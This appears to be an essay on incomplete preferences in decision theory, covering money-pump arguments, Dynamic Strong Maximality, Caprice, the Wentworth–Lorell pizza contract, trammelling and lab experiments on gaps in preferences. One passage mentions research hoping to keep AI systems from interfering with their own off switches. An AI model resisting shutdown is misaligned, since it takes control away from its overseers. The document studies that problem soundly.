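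Dynamic Strong Maximality also gives sensible results after a mistake. When the agent has turned down A and only A- and A-- remain, Thornley's policy, an informal forerunner of the rule, permits neither. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, clause (a) eliminates A--. Clause (b) compares A- only with other available plans that satisfy (a), and there are none, so the agent may take A-.

### Is it cheating to consult past options?

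Suppose two agents have the same preferences and each holds B. One started with B, and the other gave up A for it. If a trader offers A- to both, Dynamic Strong Maximality lets only the first agent accept, although both face the same choice from here on. This violates Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability.

Like the victims in Gustafsson's arguments, both agents may know the tree in advance. What the second agent uses in addition is its memory.

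Consistency over time is also easy to achieve if a rule is allowed to use memory. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) discusses a version of dynamic consistency that requires a rule to recommend, at every point, exactly those of its original plans that are still possible. Any method of choosing among complete plans, even a terrible one, can meet this condition by repeating its original recommendations.

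Petersen's rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. When the agent with the flats refuses A-, it has no preference between A- and B, so something other than its preferences has to settle the choice. Bradley similarly argues that an agent's preferences can explain why it didn't choose certain options, but often not why it chose one of the remaining options. To explain that, we have to look to other factors, such as salience or social norms. A remembered menu seems no worse a basis for choosing than these.

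The rule doesn't rely on redescribing outcomes either. A- is the same flat for both agents, and neither gets extra utility from keeping to a plan. If we saw an agent that followed the rule go from A to B to A- in a tree it knew, we would have to give up our account of its preferences.

So we can legitimately use the rule to show that an agent can have gaps and still avoid dominated plans. We may not be able to use it to show that such an agent is rational, because Gustafsson can insist that a rational agent disregards lost options whether or not it has a preference to act on, a claim Petersen's theorems don't address.

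### The cost in memory and computation

When chance events are involved, the agent has to remember which flats it has turned down and also know what it would have done if the events had turned out differently. Suppose it accepts B, the coin lands tails, and the trader offers A-. Accepting A- is fine if the agent would also have accepted A+ on heads. But if it would have kept B on heads, accepting A- means following the one dominated plan in the table.

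An agent with a single utility function doesn't need to remember any of this. It can use dynamic programming, a form of backward induction that records only the best option at each choice. The method relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the choices that remain. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that decision makers who depart from expected utility can't use this method if their choices depend on more than the part of the decision tree still ahead. He interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes versions of it that avoid money pumps and other dominated strategies while keeping the computation manageable.

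The agent with the flats can still use part of the method. If one way of continuing is worse than another for both space and quiet, the agent can discard the worse one immediately, because any plan that includes it could be improved. But several continuations often remain, and the agent can't make each choice among them separately. If the trader's second offer could be any one of ten flats, and there is a gap between each of them and B, the agent has 2^10 = 1,024 ways to plan its answers, some of which may be dominated. An agent that added up the scores would need only ten comparisons.

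As a shortcut, the agent can pick positive weights for space and quiet at the start and maximize the weighted sum until the trading ends. This always produces an undominated plan, and the agent has to remember only the weights. It can pick new weights when it meets another trader, but within each tree it will act exactly like an agent with complete preferences.

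## Do agents with gaps come to act as if their preferences were complete?

An agent with gaps may use fixed weights as a shortcut to save computation. But some writers suspect that even without fixed weights, such agents will be pushed over many choices to act as if their preferences were complete. This supposed drift is called trammelling.

The main argument that agents with gaps come to act as if their preferences were complete is in *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell. Four years earlier, in *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth had compared an agent with gaps to a committee whose members can each veto any change. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members have a reason to give up some of their vetoes, and that the committee's preferences become complete when they do.

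### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the committee. John and David are sharing a pizza, and they have these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza for the one they have, and they trade only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a committee, they therefore have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

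Under the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, David and John hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy. In the second, they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Without the contract they refuse both offers, so David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. With the contract they accept both, so David's is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John's is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. David gains 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, while John loses 1 in the first and gains 2 in the second.

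They have to sign the contract before they know which case they are in. If they already hold mushroom and the only offer they will get is anchovy, John has nothing to gain by signing.

The contract improves the committee's overall chances, turning an even chance of mushroom or anchovy into an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. But whichever case arises, the committee does not prefer what the contract gives it to what it would have had. The argument therefore needs Stochastic Dominance, the principle that Francis and Gustafsson defend. Under the rival principle, Statewise Maximality, the committee may reasonably decline to sign. Lederman's Negative Dominance does not conflict with the argument, because one possible result of signing (pepperoni) is strictly better than one possible result of not signing (mushroom).

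### Balancing unequal odds

The contract can hurt one of the two men if the second trade comes up much more often than the first. Let the chance of holding mushroom be 1/4 and the chance of holding anchovy be 3/4. If they refuse both offers, David expects 2.5 and John 1.25. If they accept both, John expects 2.5 but David expects only 2.25, so David won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide which vetoes the men give up. Suppose John always gives up his veto, while David gives up his with probability q. They then end up with anchovy in every mushroom case, and in those anchovy cases where David keeps his veto. To leave the overall chance of anchovy at 3/4, they need

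1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − q) = 3/4,

which gives q = 1/3. They now have a 3/4 chance of anchovy, as before, and a 1/4 chance of pepperoni in place of a 1/4 chance of mushroom. David expects 2.75 and John 1.5, so each of them gains 0.25.

With these utilities, both men gain from any q between 1/6 and 2/3. David would like it to be low and John would like it to be high, so they would have to bargain. The advantage of 1/3 is that nobody needs to know how strongly either man feels, because it only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

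Whichever way the draw goes, a utility function now fits the committee's trades. If David gives up his veto, the committee has the full ranking described earlier. If he keeps it, the committee won't swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction but ranks both above mushroom, and we can treat those two as tied.

### Strong incompleteness

The general version of the argument concerns preferences that Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if, for some options X, Y and Z, it prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do the flats A-, A and B. The sweetening test looks for the same pattern by checking whether an agent with no preference between two options still has none after one is slightly improved.

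The first claim is that an agent with such preferences can always do better by adding to them at random. It adds a preference for Z over X with probability p, and a preference for Y over Z with probability q. Raising p makes the agent end up with Z more often, and raising q makes it end up with Z less often. If setting both to 1 makes the agent get Z more often than it originally did, lowering p far enough restores the original frequency. If it makes the agent get Z less often, lowering q does the same, as in the pizza example. The net effect is to turn some chance of X into a chance of Y.

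The second claim is that preferences without strong incompleteness already fit a utility function. The construction starts with each option in its own group and merges two groups if the agent has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other. When no more groups can be merged, they form a ranking, because if the agent preferred a member of one group to a member of another but had no preference between some other pair from the two groups, we could find three options that showed strong incompleteness. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives the utilities.

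Wentworth and Lorell infer from these claims that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that can bind itself will keep adding preferences as long as it can gain by doing so, and will be a utility maximizer by the time it stops.

### What the contract argument assumes

Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. One is that John and David are short-sighted when they trade, considering only whether they like the new pizza better than the old one, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. This would make sense if something else, such as a designer or natural selection, had set the preferences in advance for an agent that doesn't look ahead.

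If the men do look ahead, the pizzas' utilities are no longer the right numbers to use. Suppose the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who will give up sausage pizzas to get mushroom ones. A mushroom pizza is then worth having because it can be traded, though neither man likes it much. Its value falls as the time for trading runs out, or if the men learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract covering all these possibilities would need to specify a policy for trading rather than a ranking of pizzas.

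John and David may also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there might be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance between John and David might help. Both trades also need some chance of coming up. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* described a contract in which two men would trade one's life for the other's and later trade back. Nobody would agree to the first trade, because the second is impossible. Another commenter doubted that members would always reach a deal, because contracts can be expensive to make and because economists have shown that even rational traders sometimes fail to make a trade that would benefit them both.

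The argument also applies to financial markets, which were Wentworth's main example of a system with gaps. If traders could all gain from a contract that completed the market's preferences, a third party could arrange it and keep a share of the gains. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that either markets behave like a single utility maximizer or someone is missing a chance to profit. But the second could be true if contracts are expensive, so the argument doesn't show that real markets have complete preferences.

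### Three plans that the committee may follow

In the case with equal odds, accepting both offers is only one way to improve on refusing both. The committee has four plans:

| Plan | If holding mushroom | If holding anchovy | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
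| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Accepting both is better for each man than refusing both, so refusing both is dominated and isn't the best plan under any weighting of their utilities. Nothing dominates the other three plans, and each is best under some weighting. If David's utility has a weight of w and John's has a weight of 1 − w, the plans, in the order of the table, are worth 1.5 + 0.5w, 1 + 2w, 2 + 0.5w and 2.5 − w. Accepting only pepperoni is best if w is below 1/3, accepting both if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and accepting only anchovy if w is above 2/3.

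So if we watch a committee follow one of the three undominated plans, we can always find a utility function that it appears to be maximizing. This isn't true of every undominated option. In an earlier example, flat C was undominated, but no weighting of space and quiet made it the best. It is true of every undominated plan in a finite set if the agent can also choose between plans by tossing coins, because some coin toss then dominates any option like C.

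Choosing whatever is best on at least one weighting resembles a rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi recommended for agents with several probability distributions. The rule, often called E-admissibility, allows the agent to choose any act that is best according to at least one of its distributions. Cailloux and Destercke point out that Levi's rule selects acts without producing even an incomplete ranking of them.

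No single utility function over pizzas permits the three undominated plans and forbids the fourth, refusing both, as the rule does. Accepting only anchovy and accepting only pepperoni yield, between them, two anchovy pizzas, one mushroom and one pepperoni. Refusing both and accepting both yield the same four pizzas, so the two pairs of plans must have the same total expected utility. If a function gave the three undominated plans the same expected utility, it would have to give refusing both that utility too, and so could not forbid it.

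The same difficulty arises when economists try to infer a consumer's preferences from her purchases. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a consumer called Ann with two utility functions, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts she buys of two goods. Suppose she can afford either three units of the first good or two of the second. The first function ranks the three units higher (3 to 2) and the second ranks the two units higher (4 to 3), so she has a gap and might buy either. An economist who sees her sometimes buy one and sometimes the other may conclude that she is indifferent, and so predict that she will always buy the first good if it becomes slightly cheaper. But if the lower price lets her afford 3.3 units of the first good, she still has a gap and may go on buying the second.

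### Thornley's reply

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the contract only repairs a fault in the committee's trading rule. He proposed another rule, which he called Caprice after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, an agent should not make a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose any of the remaining series.

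Like Dynamic Strong Maximality, Caprice forbids only one of the four plans, the one that refuses both offers. A committee that follows Caprice gains nothing by signing the contract, because signing would only commit it to a plan it might have followed anyway.

Thornley saw a dilemma for anyone who thinks that gaps put an agent under pressure to change its preferences. If the agent looks ahead, it can follow Caprice and avoid dominated plans. If it doesn't look ahead, it may well miss a gain, but it won't know that it has, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He compared such an agent to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket and never learns that it would have won.

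The contract argument still works if a far-sighted designer chooses the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley called this "a cool result in its own right", but said that it doesn't support the conclusion people usually want from coherence arguments, that an advanced agent will complete its preferences by itself. A designer who wanted an agent with gaps could leave them there.

Even the designer may have nothing to gain. In an example of Thornley's, adapted here to the flats, the agent holds A and a trader offers B. Half the time, accepting leads to a further offer of A+; the other half, refusing leads to a further offer of B+. A short-sighted agent can't tell which case it is in. If it keeps A with probability p, its chance of making the wrong first move is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. The contract helps in the pizza example because the men hold different pizzas in the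 two cases and so can respond differently.

This is also an exception to the first general claim. The agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, but if it has inertia it keeps A in both cases, and no commitment is better for both space and quiet. Taking B and then A+ if possible, or keeping A and then taking B+ if possible, gives average scores of (7, 6), which isn't better than A's (10, 2) in both respects. The odds can't be balanced because the agent never ends up with B, so any commitment that could lead to B raises its overall chance of B. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover options that have no chance of occurring.

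Wentworth replied to Thornley that foresight isn't enough for Caprice, since an agent can think about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. He suspected that Thornley's counterexamples depend on small decision trees, in which most trades have no chance of occurring. In a larger world with many possible trades, he expected them to matter much less.

Thornley responded that uncertainty about offers makes little difference in principle. Suppose accepting B leads to an offer of A+ with a probability of 1/2, and the agent expects to accept that offer. The agent can then treat the first choice as one between A and an even chance of A+ or B. It should take the option it prefers, or may take either if there is a gap between them.

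Another commenter thought that keeping A must be a mistake here, since the alternative would give the agent either A+, which it prefers to A, or B, which it doesn't rank below A. Thornley replied that this reasoning leads to cyclic preferences, as it did for the earlier agent that ignored its gaps when comparing three gambles.

Thornley makes the stronger case in this exchange, at least on whether gaps force an agent into dominated plans. Wentworth's remark about larger worlds is more relevant to how an agent that follows such a rule will look to an observer.

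### Petersen's results on trammelling

Petersen, who introduced Dynamic Strong Maximality in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, counts an agent as trammelled when repeated choice shrinks the set of options it is permitted to choose. He argues that an agent that knows its decision tree is never trammelled in this sense, because it chooses among whole plans and can still reach any option that was permissible at the start.

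He likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay, and we couldn't have made the prediction before it set off.

It is harder to rule out trammelling when the agent gets offers that it had never considered. Petersen extends the rule to these cases by forbidding the agent to pick anything if it knew that it could have had something better before. The extended rule ignores any surprises that lay down branches the agent didn't take. He proves different results for two kinds of surprise:

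- If the surprise brings new trades but no new options, there is no trammelling. Any two flats that the agent was free to choose between remain open to it for as long as both are available.
- If the surprise brings new options, the agent can be trammelled. Suppose it gives up A for B, believing that this is the last trade, and the trader then offers A-. The agent has a gap between B and A-, but it must refuse because it could have had A. It will now reliably choose B over A-, as if it preferred B.

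Petersen shows that trammelling of the second kind has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The best option in each class then stays permissible however often the tree grows. For instance, if A-, A and A+ form one class and B-, B and B+ form another, the agent can always choose freely between A+ and B+ if both are available.

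This guarantee protects only the best options, and many preferences don't divide into the classes it needs. For example, if we add a flat that is worse than both A and B in every respect, the agent can compare it with each of them but still can't compare A with B. Sausage and cheese cause the same problem among the pizzas. Petersen has a result that doesn't need the classes, but it covers only unranked options that are not strictly worse than any option the agent has preferences about. His results on surprises also don't cover trees with chance events.

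### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that misses the worry. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one permissible plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He didn't see why the agent would be any less trammelled just because we might not know in advance which complete preferences it will imitate. In his view, the rule moves all the trammelling to the beginning. He was thinking of Thornley's hope of using gaps to stop AI systems from interfering with their own off switches, and for that purpose he said he cared about what the agent does, not what else it was permitted to do.

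Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent that takes B when it could have had A+ might take A+ the next time it has the same choice. He also thinks it matters which plans were permissible, because an agent that regards two plans as equally acceptable has no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

Thornley partly agrees with Wentworth. He accepts that within a money pump, an agent with gaps that keeps to its plan acts as if it had completed its preferences. For example, in the pump that runs from A to B to A-, we can interpret the agent as indifferent between A and B and as preferring both to A-.

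Much of this disagreement depends on how many of an agent's choices a single plan covers. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B+ on Monday and between B and A+ on Tuesday, and treats these as separate problems. Its gaps allow it to take A on Monday and B on Tuesday. But if it knows from the start that a fair coin will decide which of the two choices it gets, planning to take A in the first and B in the second would be a mistake, because planning to take B+ and A+ is better by Stochastic Dominance. In the coin case, each of its undominated plans fits some fixed exchange rate between space and quiet.

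The more varied the choices a plan covers, the narrower the range of exchange rates that fit it. If an agent planned its whole life as one large decision tree, and could toss coins to choose between plans, we could describe everything it did with a single weighted sum, because it would never make another plan that might use different weights. Wentworth is right about such an agent, and his point about larger worlds strengthens his case. But nobody could have worked out the weights beforehand from the agent's preferences, which allow all of them. And an agent that plans for one trader at a time, or keeps meeting choices it hadn't considered, needn't settle on one exchange rate.

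We can learn only so much from one sequence of trades, even when the agent doesn't seem to have settled on anything. In another exchange in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley imagined an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. If the first two swaps mean that the agent is indifferent between A and B, it should prefer B+ to A. A commenter replied that the agent might like A best and could have accepted B knowing it would soon get A back, since a utility maximizer doesn't have to take the shortest route.

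### Would an agent choose to fill its gaps?

If Caprice or Dynamic Strong Maximality already protects an agent from money pumps, the agent gains nothing more by completing its preferences. But Thornley concedes that it loses nothing either. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would reverse the preference, because it would later choose Y, which it now ranks below X. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to resist coming to prefer X, because it doesn't now rank X below Y. So the agent's preferences give it no reason to fill its gaps, and nothing obviously stops it from filling them. One commenter suggested that Caprice completes an agent's preferences anyway, a little at a time, because each new choice commits it to one option over another. Thornley accepted that this could happen after enough varied choices, but said that it might take a very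 long time.

Small differences in effort could then decide whether an agent commits to a fixed set of weights. Making a binding commitment takes some effort, but an agent with fixed weights doesn't have to remember what it has turned down, and it has far fewer plans to compare.

A related claim from these discussions is that for any capable agent with gaps, we could build a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, often trivially, and that this second agent would tend to be simpler. The claim that we could build such an agent looks right for the agents considered here, since an agent with fixed positive weights never follows a dominated plan.

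However, the existence of such an agent doesn't show that the original one will turn into it. There are also many such agents, and they behave very differently from one another. In the same comments, someone argued that an agent with gaps lacks only a function for breaking ties between options it is almost indifferent about, and that the choice of function hardly matters. This might be true of very small gaps, but it isn't true of the flats. With a weight of 0.9 on space, A is worth 9.2 and B only 3.6. With a weight of 0.1, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 8.4. Either agent would give up the other flat for a noticeably worse version of its favourite, whereas the agent with gaps has no reason to pay for a swap in either direction.

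## Which choices does each description rule out?

A description of an agent is informative only if some choices would prove it false. In a small enough trading problem, we can count those choices.

Suppose an agent always holds a mug, a pen or a lamp, and a trader sometimes offers to swap it for one of the others for a one-cent fee. The agent has no memory, so its answer depends only on what it holds and what the trader offers. It can face six offers, two for each item it might hold, and it accepts or refuses each one, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible policies. With four items there are twelve offers and 2^12 = 4,096 policies.

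| Description | Policies it fits, three items | Policies it fits, four items |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function over the items | 13 | 75 |
| Transitive preferences with inertia | 19 | 219 |
| No cycle of accepted trades | 25 | 543 |
| Endowment-indexed utility | 64 | 4,096 |

Every policy that fits one row also fits the rows below it.

A cent is too little to outweigh any difference in utility, so an agent with a utility function over the items pays a cent for a swap exactly when the new item has higher utility. Its choices therefore depend only on how it ranks the items, and there are 13 ways to rank three items, counting ties. In one of these rankings all three items are tied, and an agent with that ranking refuses every trade.

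Transitive preferences with inertia add six policies, in which the agent accepts just one of the six offers. For example, it might pay to swap the mug for the lamp and refuse everything else. No utility function over the items fits this. The agent won't swap the pen for the mug or the mug for the pen, so those two would need equal utility. The same is true of the pen and the lamp, so all three items would need equal utility, and the lamp couldn't have more than the mug. An agent would make these choices if it strictly preferred the lamp to the mug and had a gap between the pen and each of the other two.

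If we require only that the agent's accepted trades contain no cycle, six more policies are allowed. Under each, the agent accepts two trades in sequence but refuses to trade the first item directly for the last. The person who prefers the lamp to the pen and the pen to the mug, but has a gap between the lamp and the mug, follows one of these policies. There are six because three items can be ordered in six ways.

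The other 39 policies contain a cycle, so a trader could collect cents from the agent forever. In 37, the agent pays to swap some pair of items in both directions. In the remaining two, it pays to trade around all three items in one direction and refuses the reverse trades. Endowment-indexed utility fits all 39 because the agent's ranking of the items can change after every trade, which is the untestability Mandler complained of.

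With three items, 12 of the 25 policies that a trader can't pump fit no utility function over the items. With four items, that rises to 468 of 543.

The count leaves out agents that detect cycles or remember what they have turned down. An agent that can remember one earlier offer and its own answer can be in 6 situations when it gets its first offer. Each of these leads to two possible holdings, with two possible second offers for each, so there are 24 situations for the second offer. The agent can accept or refuse in each of the 30 situations, which gives 2^30 policies, or just over a billion. For each of these policies, Shah's construction gives a utility function over histories that the policy maximizes.

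### Larger fees and fixed ownership premiums

The policies that accept a single offer fit no utility function when the fee is small, but they can fit one when the fee is larger. Suppose the mug is worth nothing to an agent, the pen $2 and the lamp $4, and the trader charges $3 per swap. The agent will pay to swap the mug for the lamp and will refuse every other swap. The trader can rule out this explanation by cutting the fee to a cent, because an agent with these values will then also swap the mug for the pen.

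Lowering the fee doesn't rule out a fixed ownership premium, like the $3 that could explain the mug owner's refusals. With three items, a fixed premium can explain all 19 policies that fit transitive preferences with inertia.

With four items, a fixed premium can explain only 183 of the 219, and the agent with the flats is one of the exceptions. That agent will swap A- for A and A for A+. If owning a flat adds k to its value, then A+ must be worth over 2k more than A-, not counting the premium. But the agent also refuses to swap A- for B or B for A+, so B is worth at most k more than A-, and A+ at most k more than B. That means A+ is worth at most 2k more than A-, which is a contradiction. Choices among these four flats can therefore distinguish a fixed premium from gaps in the agent's preferences.

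### Choosing the yardstick in advance

Wentworth suggested in 2024 that coherence arguments get their content from resources chosen in advance. To call a strategy wasteful, we must already have in mind something that it wastes. After watching a system, we can always invent quantities that it uses perfectly, as Shah's construction does. But the system may still waste money, energy or anything else that we chose beforehand for reasons of our own, so the claim that it uses those resources efficiently could be false.

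Suppose we decide in advance to test whether an agent can end up with the item it started with and less money. Of the 64 policies, 39 fail this test and 25 pass. If we instead judge the agent by resale value, with the lamp selling for $30, the pen for $20 and the mug for $10, only one policy takes every profitable swap and refuses the rest.

The resale test is strict because it ignores what the agent wants. Someone who keeps the mug because she likes it fails the test, though she has lost nothing by her own standards. So specifying which resources count makes the claim testable, but the claim is then about whether the agent is good at getting particular things, rather than whether its choices are consistent with each other.

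Wentworth himself acknowledged that an agent might be powerful because it produces enormous amounts of a resource, even if it uses that resource badly. He also expected real agents to be only approximately efficient, and he knew of no theorem about approximate coherence.

### Telling gaps from ties by trading

All the policies in the table concern swaps from a known holding. We learn less from one-off choices alone. Mandler (2009) showed in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that one-off choices can never distinguish indifference from incompleteness, but sequences of trades can.

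In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, Mandler (2025) defines an agent as indifferent between two options when exactly the same things are better than each, and exactly the same things are worse. This is stricter than the everyday idea of a tie. By this definition, the coffee drinker isn't indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, because she prefers three lumps to one but not to two.

The definition is equivalent to a test with trades. An agent is indifferent between two options exactly when adding a swap between them can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one. For the agent with the flats, swapping B for A- is harmless on its own, but if it first swaps A for B, the two trades take it from A to A-, so it isn't indifferent between A and B. The agent that adds up the two scores can safely add the swap of A for B to any sequence, because it never accepts A- for B.

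An experimenter can also run the sweetening test as a sequence of trades. If someone chooses A over B, willingly swaps A for B, and then refuses to swap B for A plus $1, that is evidence of a gap. Accepting the last offer wouldn't show indifference, because someone with a gap could accept it too.

### Paying to postpone a choice

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked people to choose between lotteries and sure amounts, and let them postpone the choice at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent between the two has no obvious reason to pay, because she could take either one now and be just as well off.

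Danan and Ziegelmeyer measured indecision by taking the range of sure amounts that a person couldn't rank against a lottery and dividing its width by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. For example, if a lottery pays $20 or nothing and someone can't compare it with any amount from $7 to $9, her score is 2/20 = 0.1. They concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and that their subjects were risk averse even after allowing for this incompleteness.

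But people with complete preferences may also pay to wait, since they might expect to be in a different mood next week or to learn more about how much they need the money. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the experiment reveals indecision only if we assume that incomplete preferences are linked to a wish to stay flexible.

### Two urns and a coin

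Cettolin and Riedl looked for choices that complete preferences would make very unlikely. They showed people two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Everyone knew how many balls of each colour were in urn A, but a colleague who took no other part in the experiment had secretly filled urn B. Participants picked a winning colour and would receive €15 if a ball of that colour came out of their urn.

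Each participant made 21 choices between the urns. Urn A contained 100 red balls in the first choice, 95 in the second, and so on down to none, while urn B stayed the same. Participants could also choose an option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device would pick the urn.

Suppose a participant who bets on red thinks urn B is as good as a 42% chance of winning. She should choose urn A when it has 45 or more red balls and urn B when urn A has 40 or fewer. If she values urn B at exactly 40%, she may choose the random device once, when urn A has 40 red balls. Even someone who dislikes unknown odds and ranks options by their lowest expected utility gives urn B a single value, so she has at most one tie. But a participant whose probabilities for urn B run from 0.33 to 0.47, and who doesn't reduce them to a single value, can't rank the urns when urn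 A has 35, 40 or 45 red balls, so she may use the device three times.

Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the 55 participants for making plainly bad choices, such as taking a certain loss over urn B. Of the remaining 35, 23% never chose the device, 29% chose it once and 48% chose it at least twice. They report that including everyone gives qualitatively the same results.

Two further experiments tested other explanations:

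- If people used the device because they were careless or couldn't be bothered with small differences, they should also use it when no odds are unknown. Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a sure €7.50, and 90% of the participants then used the device at most once.
- If people had a range of probabilities for urn B, a larger prize should move their indecision to higher chances of winning from urn A. With a prize of €20 for urn B, a risk-neutral person with probabilities from 0.33 to 0.47 should find the urns hard to compare when urn A offers a 45% to 60% chance. The use of the device did shift upward, with significant increases at 55% and 60%.

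The larger prize should also have widened the range of undecided choices. The average number of these choices rose from 2.1 to 2.6, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

People might also choose the coin toss because they like randomizing. Their preferences could still be complete if they regarded the coin toss as better than either urn. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a new experiment that tested this possibility. According to *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022), participants had to pay to keep the coin toss. Someone who prefers the coin toss should be willing to pay a little for it, whereas someone who just can't choose between the urns need not be.

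Of the participants who had repeatedly used the device, about half behaved as if they had gaps and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The choices of the rest fitted both explanations. Around half of all participants showed the original pattern, so perhaps a quarter of the total gave clear evidence of gaps. This result is much weaker than the 2015 one seemed to be, but more convincing, because it distinguishes gaps from a taste for randomizing, which was the most serious alternative.

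In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a payment scheme that let them identify all the behaviour that broad classes of complete preferences could produce. They found that choices that violate expected utility often fall outside even this wide range. They conclude that people deliberately randomize for three distinct reasons: they are indifferent, they want to hedge, or they cannot rank the options.

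### Inconsistent answers

People with gaps in their preferences may also reveal them by answering inconsistently when they have to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found more inconsistencies and preference reversals when they forced subjects to choose. Besides measuring incompleteness directly, they report indirect evidence of it in up to 98% of subjects.

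Cailloux and Destercke describe an older example from the psychologist Amos Tversky and his colleagues, who asked about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people supplied a missing figure to make two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

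Cailloux and Destercke count a preference as real only if it stays the same under irrelevant changes in how someone asks about it. By that standard, many people had no preference about the beach. Random slips in a complete ranking wouldn't explain the result, because the answers shifted in a predictable direction. But the question may have changed what people wanted, so that they had a complete but different ranking for each question. Nielsen and Rigotti's high figure should be read with similar caution, because people can be inconsistent for reasons other than gaps in their ranking.

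### Measuring the size of a gap

Karni and Vierø propose three measures of incompleteness. To measure how incomplete an agent's beliefs are, they compare a bet on an uncertain event with lotteries that have the same prizes but known odds, and find the range of odds at which the agent can't rank the lottery against the bet. To measure how incomplete its tastes are, they find the range of sure amounts that the agent can't rank against a lottery with known odds. The range of sure amounts that the agent can't rank against the bet measures both together.

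Bewley's agent has probabilities for event E that range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the incompleteness of its beliefs is 0.2. Its tastes are complete because it cares only about expected money. For the bet that pays 100, the overall measure is 60 − 40 = 20. With more complicated preferences, beliefs and tastes interact, and the overall measure isn't simply the sum of the other two.

These measures lead to predictions about trade. Suppose an investor holds equal numbers of two securities, one of which pays $1 if E occurs and the other $1 if it doesn't. If she is averse to risk and gives E a probability of 0.5, she will keep equal numbers only when the two have the same price. If her probabilities for E instead range from 0.4 to 0.6 and she has inertia, she won't trade while the first security costs between 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as the second. A wider range of probabilities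 makes her trade less, and it makes the trades she does make harder to predict because more portfolios are then acceptable to her.

A cautious investor who ranks portfolios by their lowest expected utility would also hold on to this portfolio over a range of prices, but only because it pays the same whether or not E occurs. An experimenter who wants to tell the two investors apart should therefore start both with unequal numbers of the two securities, so that the payoff depends on E. Only the investor whose preferences have gaps will then keep her portfolio when prices change slightly.

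Learning more doesn't always close a gap. Karni and Vierø imagine an urn of blue, green and yellow balls. An agent gives blue a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, green between 0 and 1/3, and yellow between 1/3 and 2/3. It then learns that there are no yellow balls. If blue and green each had a probability of 1/3, blue now has a probability of 1/2. If green had a probability of 0, blue is now certain. The range for blue now runs from 1/2 to 1, so its width has grown from 1/3 to 1/2.

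To measure the incompleteness of someone's beliefs, Karni and Vierø ask her to report a lower and an upper probability for E. A computer then draws a number r between 0 and 1:

- If r is no higher than her lower figure, she gets the bet on E.
- If r is at least as high as her upper figure, she gets a lottery with the same prizes and a probability r of winning.
- If r is in between, she may choose between the bet and the lottery later, but both now pay slightly less.

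Karni and Vierø show that, if the cost of delay is small enough, a person does best to report her true range. If she reports too narrow a range, she gives up the chance to decide later in cases where she would value it, and if she reports too wide a range, she pays for a delay she doesn't need.

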